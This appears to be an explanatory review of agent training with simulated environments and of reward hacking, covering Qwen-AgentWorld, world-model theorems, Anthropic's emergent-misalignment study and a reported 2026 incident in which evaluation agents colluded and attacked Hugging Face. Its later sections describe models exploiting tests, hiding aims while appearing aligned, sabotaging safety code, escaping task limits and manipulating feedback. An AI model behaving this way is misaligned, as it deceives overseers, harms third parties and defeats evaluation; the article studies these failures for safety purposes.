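To test the simulators, Zuo and colleagues recorded other models working in real environments and selected 2,170 turns. For each turn, a simulator received the real history and the next action and predicted what the environment would return. GPT-5.2 then compared the prediction with the real output. The contents of a file had to match exactly if the file had been written earlier in the session, but only had to be plausible if the history had never shown them. Any valid process number was acceptable.

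| Model | Terminal | Software projects | Search | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, the starting model | 55.30 | 64.44 | 30.81 | 54.74 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.73 | 68.49 | 37.82 | 58.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 37.26 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | 64.10 | 35.14 | 56.59 |

Qwen-AgentWorld had the highest average of the 16 models tested, but it led GPT-5.4 by less than half a point out of 100. Training made a clearer difference, raising the larger model's score by about 4 points and the smaller one's by 8.7. Search was hardest for every model, and the best score there was Qwen-AgentWorld's 37.82. Real search results depend on changing web pages, which a simulator cannot look up.

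A separate test used programs to check selected predictions and a language model to catch wrong answers that the programs had accepted. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 72.93%. The text of *Qwen-AgentWorld* ranks its own model second, at 67.12%, but two Claude models score higher in the paper's table, which puts the model fourth. Training raised the model's average on this test from 60.04% to 67.12% but lowered its search score from 63.50% to 58.95%.

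In another experiment, the team ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal data alone, using a model not previously trained as a simulator. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 and its search score from 20.2 to 32.0. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. However, the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, and a model that had learned which outputs the judge scores highly would also improve in several domains at once.

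### Practising in a simulated world

The team then used the simulator to train agents by reinforcement learning and tested them in real environments. In one experiment, the team simulated 4,000 tasks for OpenClaw, a platform for digital assistants that the simulator had not been trained on. Training on these tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score on the Claw-Eval test from 65.4 to 69.7. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the score rose only to 66.7, so specialised training made the simulator more useful.

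Simulated practice did not always help. Tool Decathlon is a set of multi-step tasks involving 32 software applications, and MCPMark is another test of tool use:

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated practice | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Zuo and colleagues attribute the poor result without control instructions to the simulator, which had too little information about the environment to respond accurately. In the controlled version, the prompts described hidden facts, such as the contents of databases, and specified when the simulator should produce errors or hold back results and what final state the task required. The improvement may therefore come from more accurate facts, well-chosen obstacles, or both.

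For search, the team built 1,000 invented worlds, each based on a database of a few hundred made-up facts. One world contained a ranking of smartphones from 2029, with real brands but models that do not exist. An agent cannot answer questions about these phones from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to mistake these facts for real ones later than it would be with plausible errors about real phones.

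WideSearch tests whether an agent can fill in a table with facts from the real web. The 35-billion-parameter agent's score for individual table cells rose from 34.0 to 50.3 after it practised in the invented worlds. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps.

This comparison does not show that simulated search is better training than real search. The team told the simulator to withhold complete answers from its search results, so the agent had to open pages to find them, and the number it opened per attempt rose from about 2.5 to 4. Live search results often contained enough information in their short summaries, and the agent trained on them opened only about 1.5 pages per attempt. The questions must have differed too, since questions about invented facts can't be answered from the real web. A fairer test would give both agents similar questions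 and shorten the real search results in the same way.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

The same training can also prepare a model to act. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to predict single observations, then tested it as an agent with no further training:

| Test | Before prediction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
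| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| WideSearch, individual cells | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| BFCL v4, calling functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The prediction training included no tool calls, no tasks with several turns, and no data from the kinds of environment in the last two tests. The explicit predictions in the model's reasoning on terminal tasks also became more accurate, rising from 69.9% correct to 78.3%.

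In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough and ran out of time trying variations of that change. After the training, it predicted that the server would check the recipient before looking up the route, so it added the list's addresses to the table of valid recipients. The model wrote this prediction in its reasoning before it chose the fix, which ECHO's test scores alone could not show.

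The models' developers ran all of these tests themselves. They did not compare the trained model with one given the same amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning task, so part of the gain may come from practice at reasoning in general.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, February 2026) tested a similar idea on smaller models. In its method, RWML, the model reasons about an action and predicts the next observation. A separate network turns the predicted and real observations into vectors, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise. This avoids using a judge that the model could learn to exploit, and it accepts correct predictions that are worded differently. But a text that says a drawer is open may have a similar vector to one that says it is closed, so the reward could miss a decisive error.

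The training data came from the model's own attempts, without demonstrations or task rewards. The researchers also left out most of the observations that were easy to predict. They used a 7-billion-parameter model for ALFWorld, the simulated household, and an 8-billion-parameter one for τ²-Bench, in which the model handles customer service requests:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
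| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Predicting observations with the next-token loss | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Next-token prediction, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

In τ²-Bench, RWML alone did about as well as training on the task reward, but in ALFWorld it did far worse. Training with RWML before training on the task reward helped in both. A language model plays the customers in τ²-Bench, so a model that learns to predict them learns partly about another model rather than about people.

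Training on the same observations with the next-token loss made both models worse at acting. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the loss rewarding exact wording over meaning. But their next-token training also included no reasoning or examples of actions, so it may have taught the models to write observations when they should have written commands. ECHO avoided that risk by training on observations and commands at the same time.

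### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Zuo and colleagues support their approach with a theorem from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The theorem shows that if an agent can reach many different goals in an environment, anyone who observes which actions it picks for each goal can work out approximately how the environment behaves.

The environment must have a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must always choose the same action given the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action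 leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat{P}-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a download works with an unknown probability, and the agent's first action must commit it to one of two outcomes over 100 downloads, either that at most $k$ of them work or that more than $k$ do. A capable agent chooses the more likely outcome, so we can raise $k$ until its choice switches. If it switches at about 90, the download works about 90% of the time.

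With $P=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.14 for goals of 11 steps and 0.045 for goals of 101 steps, so longer goals require more accurate knowledge. The agent can still miss rare events. If a command corrupts the disk once in a thousand uses, the maximum error for goals of 101 steps is about 0.005, almost five times the true probability, so the agent could treat the command as perfectly safe.

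The formula gives no limit when $n=1$. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent need not contain a world model if it optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, because it can pick the action most likely to work without estimating how likely that is.

They also tested a simple agent in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, yet the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

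A terminal does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because most of its state is hidden and the number of possible states is enormous. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to less general agents. Both results show that a sufficiently capable agent has learned a model of its environment, but neither shows that training a model to predict will make it a capable agent, which the Qwen team's experiments try to establish. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem does not show whether an agent uses the recovered model to plan.

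### Good routes and bad maps

Accurate predictions do not guarantee a coherent model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the models almost always predicted a legal turn and usually found the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible directions. The models also often failed to reach the destination when forced to take detours.

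Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to explain why correct next steps are weak evidence of a coherent world model. On a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They propose testing longer sequences instead. In navigation, for example, if two routes end at the same intersection, a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes after both. If they end at different intersections, it should accept some onward routes after one but not the other.

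The taxi models are consistent with the theorem. Reaching a single destination is a one-step goal, and the theorem guarantees nothing for such goals. For goals with more steps, the theorem would imply a perfect map, because a turn in Manhattan always leads to the same place, so $P$ is 0 or 1 and the maximum error is zero. But the theorem does not apply to a model that fails after a detour, because such a model is not general enough.

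In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found that the conclusion depended on the training routes. They tried to identify the taxi's current intersection from each taxi model's internal vectors. For the detour test, they replaced three-quarters of the model's moves, on average, with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Rides completed despite detours |
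|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with random variation | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 63.1% |

The model trained on random walks did contain an accurate map and used it to choose moves. When the researchers changed its internal vector from one intersection's to another's, its next move usually changed to suit the new location. It made illegal moves because its internal vector sometimes represented the wrong intersection. The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the correct one could become weaker than the signal for a wrong one when the taxi had already made many moves but was still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. Strengthening the correct signal raised the success rate with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

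The incoherent map therefore describes the models trained on shortest paths better than those trained on random walks. The shortest-path data contained only efficient routes, while random walks also show what happens after poor turns. A simulator trained only on experts' commands could have a similar gap, because its training data would rarely include the results of a beginner's mistakes.

The main Qwen-AgentWorld test scores one prediction at a time and always supplies the real history, so it does not measure what happens over 50 simulated turns, when each prediction becomes part of the history for the next. The closest equivalent to the taxi tests is a set of checks, run by a program, on observations that depend on an earlier change, such as reading a file after editing it. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model passed 51.2% of these checks in the terminal, compared with 42.7% for its starting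 model and 53.7% for GPT-5.4.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Reinforcement learning makes an agent better at whatever succeeds in its training environment, including actions that succeed only because the simulator is wrong. For example, a simulator might report that an installation worked even though the disk was full. An agent that never checks for free space finishes sooner and earns the same reward, so training makes the agent check less often, even though the installation would fail on a real computer.

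In the program checks on terminal commands that should fail, Qwen-AgentWorld's prediction did not contain the right error in about 22% of cases. In the OpenClaw experiment, the reward also depended on a judge's comparison of the simulated outcome with a list of expected conditions, so a false report of success could mislead both the agent and the judge. Trajectory Transformer's planner reduced a similar risk by staying close to recorded actions, but an agent that explores during training will try many actions that the simulator's data did not cover.

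Developers can use real observations to find these errors at several points. They can compare the simulator's predictions with recorded output, though the records may not include the unusual commands that a trained agent learns to exploit. They can also test the finished agent in a real environment, as the Qwen team did. Its agents improved there, so they had learned more than the simulator's mistakes. Developers could also run some of the agent's commands on a real computer during training and retrain the simulator where its predictions were wrong.

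A simulator can also consult the real environment before predicting. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, built one with read-only access to real files and databases. If an agent is considering refunding an order, the simulator looks up the order, then the customer's account, then the policy that applies to it, and predicts the reply without issuing the refund. Each lookup determines what to read next. If every record could point to any of ten others and the answer is three steps away, four reads are enough. A simulator that had to choose every read in advance could need around 900 to keep its error rate to 10%.

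Li and colleagues used this simulator to compare several plans before choosing one to carry out. On retail customer service tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator and a single simulated plan, the success rate was 66.7%, compared with 9.7% for a simulator that could not look anything up. Across all their tests, its average advantage was 40 percentage points over that kind of simulator and 12 points over one trained to predict observations. Reading the real database prevents the simulator from inventing an order, but it can only predict the effect of the refund until the agent issues it.

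## Reward hacking in Anthropic's coding environments

An agent that practises on a real computer cannot learn a simulator's mistakes. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will become much more capable if their rewards come from what their actions do in the world. An experiment at Anthropic shows what can go wrong when the reward depends on the result of running a program.

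### The case for measured consequences

Silver and Sutton criticize RLHF mainly for relying on "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges a health plan or a proposed experiment before anyone has tried it. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They propose using a *grounded* reward instead, a signal that comes from the environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results.

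People can still supply these signals. If someone bakes a cake from the agent's recipe and reports that it tastes good, the report measures a consequence, unlike an expert's opinion of the recipe. RLHS similarly distinguished judging advice immediately from judging it after a simulated outcome.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Rewarding proofs that pass this check is unusually close to rewarding what the developers want, because any proof that passes is valid.

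Most of the signals Silver and Sutton list are looser measures, such as profit, exam results and likes. Likes resemble the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update, so a reward based on users' real reactions can still favour flattery.

Silver and Sutton recognise that a single fixed signal would not produce an assistant that people can steer. They propose a reward function, itself a neural network, that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal and changes with the user's feedback. They call this *bi-level optimisation*, which we can write as

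$$\max_{\phi}\;F(\pi_\phi),\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(h_t)\Big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, $r_\phi$ is the adjustable reward function, and $F$ is the user's satisfaction with the resulting policy. The agent learns from many measurements, while a small amount of human feedback adjusts how they count toward the reward.

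Suppose a user asks an agent for help getting fitter, and the reward is the sum of daily steps divided by 10,000 and hours of sleep divided by 8, each with a weight of 0.5. A plan with 16,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 1.11, and one with 9,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep scores 0.95, so the agent recommends the first. The user then complains of exhaustion, and the weights change to 0.2 for steps and 0.8 for sleep. The plans now score 0.82 and 0.98, so the agent recommends the second.

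Silver and Sutton argue that developers can often correct a misaligned reward by trial and error. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would receive a different reward once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### Byrnes's objection

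Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He accepts that agents trained by reinforcement learning could become extremely capable, which is why he thinks the proposal is dangerous. He argues that a capable agent will look for any way to raise its reward, including ways the user would hate, and that it can influence the user's feedback too.

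In the fitness example, an agent could persuade the user that exhaustion means progress. The user would then stop complaining, and the reward function would keep its original weights. The agent could also falsify the step count. Correction by trial and error works only if people can see the problem and the agent does not interfere. An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to interfere, because changing its reward function would make it pursue something else.

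A grounded reward may still work for an agent that cannot deceive the user or alter the measurements. Such an agent has to improve the measurements honestly, so Silver and Sutton's correction process could work well for it. The disagreement is mainly about what happens as agents become more capable. Byrnes's argument applies whatever the source of the first signal, so replacing expert opinions with heart rates does not answer it.

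### Passing the tests without doing the task

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks from the environments Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The model writes and runs code on a computer, and its reward depends on whether tests pass. This reward is verifiable, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, but here the model can act on the computer that runs the tests.

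The researchers chose environments in which they knew a model could make the testing program report success even though its code did not do the task. Getting reward this way is called reward hacking.

Training reinforces reward hacking especially strongly on hard tasks. If seven honest attempts at a task fail and one exploit passes, GRPO makes the exploit more likely and the honest attempts less likely, though some of them may have been nearly correct. If a task is impossible, only exploits can earn the reward.

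But the model first has to try an exploit. The researchers made sure that their model would find the exploits by telling it about them beforehand. In one version of the experiment, they continued pre-training a model on text that included synthetic documents describing possible exploits. In another, they described the exploits in the prompt. The model then learned to exploit the tests during reinforcement learning, as they expected.

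### What else the model learned

Throughout training, MacDiarmid and colleagues asked the model about its goals and gave it invented situations, such as an outsider offering to help it escape its developers' control. Its scores for bad behaviour rose sharply when it learned to exploit the coding tests, although the training had never rewarded any of the behaviour being scored. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds.

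When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. In one, the model reasoned that its real goal was to break into Anthropic's servers, then answered that it wanted to be helpful. Across their tests, between 40% and 80% of misaligned responses had harmful reasoning before a harmless answer, so someone who read only the answers would have missed them.

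The researchers also asked the model to work on software for AI safety research, including code to detect reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage the work in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

The researchers suggest that the cause is an association the model learned from its pre-training data, in which people who cheat often have other bad traits. When the reward makes the model more likely to cheat, it may also strengthen the model's tendency to write and act like such a person.

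### Which remedies worked

To test this explanation, the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to exploit the tests, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. The added line changed what cheating meant while leaving the actions and rewards much the same, so the rewards alone cannot explain the wider misalignment.

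| Remedy | Exploiting the tests | Other bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing successful exploits, for instance by penalising them | Model did not learn it | Did not emerge |
| RLHF with ordinary chat prompts | Not aimed at it | Absent in chat-like tests, persisted when the model acted on a computer |
| RLHF with more varied prompts | Not aimed at it | Largely removed |
| Inoculation prompting | Over 99% of attempts | Reduced by 75–90% |

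The second row shows that testing a model only in chat can miss misalignment. After RLHF with chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat conversations, which are the easiest for developers to test, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training addressed this by covering situations closer to those where the problem remained.

Preventing the exploits is the most direct remedy because it corrects the reward as well as its side effects. Developers have to find the exploits first, though, and they may miss some. Inoculation prompting limits the damage from exploits they miss, but the model still learns to pass tests without doing the work, so a developer who wants working code has to solve that problem separately.

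### How natural the experiment was

The paper's title calls the misalignment "natural", and parts of the experiment support this. The tasks came from real training, and nobody trained the model on examples of sabotage or deception. But the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and selected tasks where those exploits would work. They also designed the tests to provoke extreme behaviour. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary training leads to misalignment. The trained model was a research model that Anthropic did not release.

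The synthetic documents are the most artificial part of the setup. The misalignment appeared only when the model learned to use the exploits, so the documents did not produce it on their own. Without them, however, the model might have taken much longer to discover an exploit, or never found one. The film quotation experiment depended on the starting model in the same way.

Ordinary training data can provide similar knowledge by accident. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment that records separately whether a model's answer passes the tests and whether it is mathematically correct. Developers often fine-tune a model on another model's solutions, and a few of those solutions may be exploits. When 1% of the examples were exploits, the model learned to exploit the tests during supervised fine-tuning. The behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which made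 it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. The experiment used open-weight models, so reward hacking that begins this way isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a different form of inoculation. Its training environment has 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a program that solves the problem correctly can fail them. A second version, with the vulnerabilities removed, is the control. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being an aligned model. One retells a well-known case from 2016, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game collected bonus points in an endless loop and never finished the race.

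These documents did not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking. The result supports Anthropic's central finding in a different environment, but it also limits how much of the misalignment can be explained by how the model interprets cheating. A general belief that reward hacking is harmless apparently does not protect a model as permission in the training prompt did. Permission may work because it makes the exploit part of the requested task. However, the two experiments also used different tasks and training data, which could account for the different results.

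### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software service, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents, about 60% had this as their main motive, and about 30% wanted solutions or records of other attempts. A language model made these classifications, METR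 did not check them closely, and the two motives were often hard to separate. The agents already knew how to compute the secret strings without exploiting the flaw, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject strings obtained this way. OpenAI had no such check, so the strings alone would have earned full marks.

This happened during an evaluation, so the agents did not learn the behaviour from the July scores. METR did not investigate how it arose in training. The evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which reviewed the models' written reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had become more frequent as training went on.

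In one case, the task was to recreate a software library by comparing outputs with a hidden original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, a social media post had to show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time, and was rewarded for this too. OpenAI also found that agents tried to probe systems outside their task more often during one of the runs that produced the main model in the attack.

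These findings make it plausible that training contributed to the attack. They do not show how much, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained in environments that did not reward such exploits. A model may also attempt more exploits because training has made it more capable. The circumstances of the evaluation also mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

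The incident also differs from the behaviour of Anthropic's model. METR found many attempts to deceive automated checks but only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular actions, but most continued in order to get a passing score or help other agents. Although the consequences for Hugging Face were serious, this looks more like reward hacking carried into a new setting than hostility towards the developers.

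### An accurate measure of the wrong thing

The rewards in these cases failed in two ways. In Anthropic's environments, the model interfered with the measurement, so a passing result was not reliable evidence that its code worked. Developers can fix this by protecting the testing program from the model. In the social media task, the measurement was correct because the post did show the required time. But the task's designers also wanted the agent to leave the rest of the computer alone, and the check did not cover that. Protecting the time check better would not have changed the reward.

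Developers can add more checks, but they would have to anticipate what a capable agent might do. OpenAI notes that users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to define which shortcuts are unacceptable. As part of its response, it plans to make wider use of reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning. These can penalise actions that nobody listed in advance, but they reintroduce the errors of learned rewards.

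Silver and Sutton are right that an expert who only reads a plan can misjudge how it will turn out. Measuring the result corrects that mistake, but people still have to decide which results to measure and which actions are acceptable in achieving them. So environment feedback can be accurate about an outcome and still be a poor measure of what people wanted.
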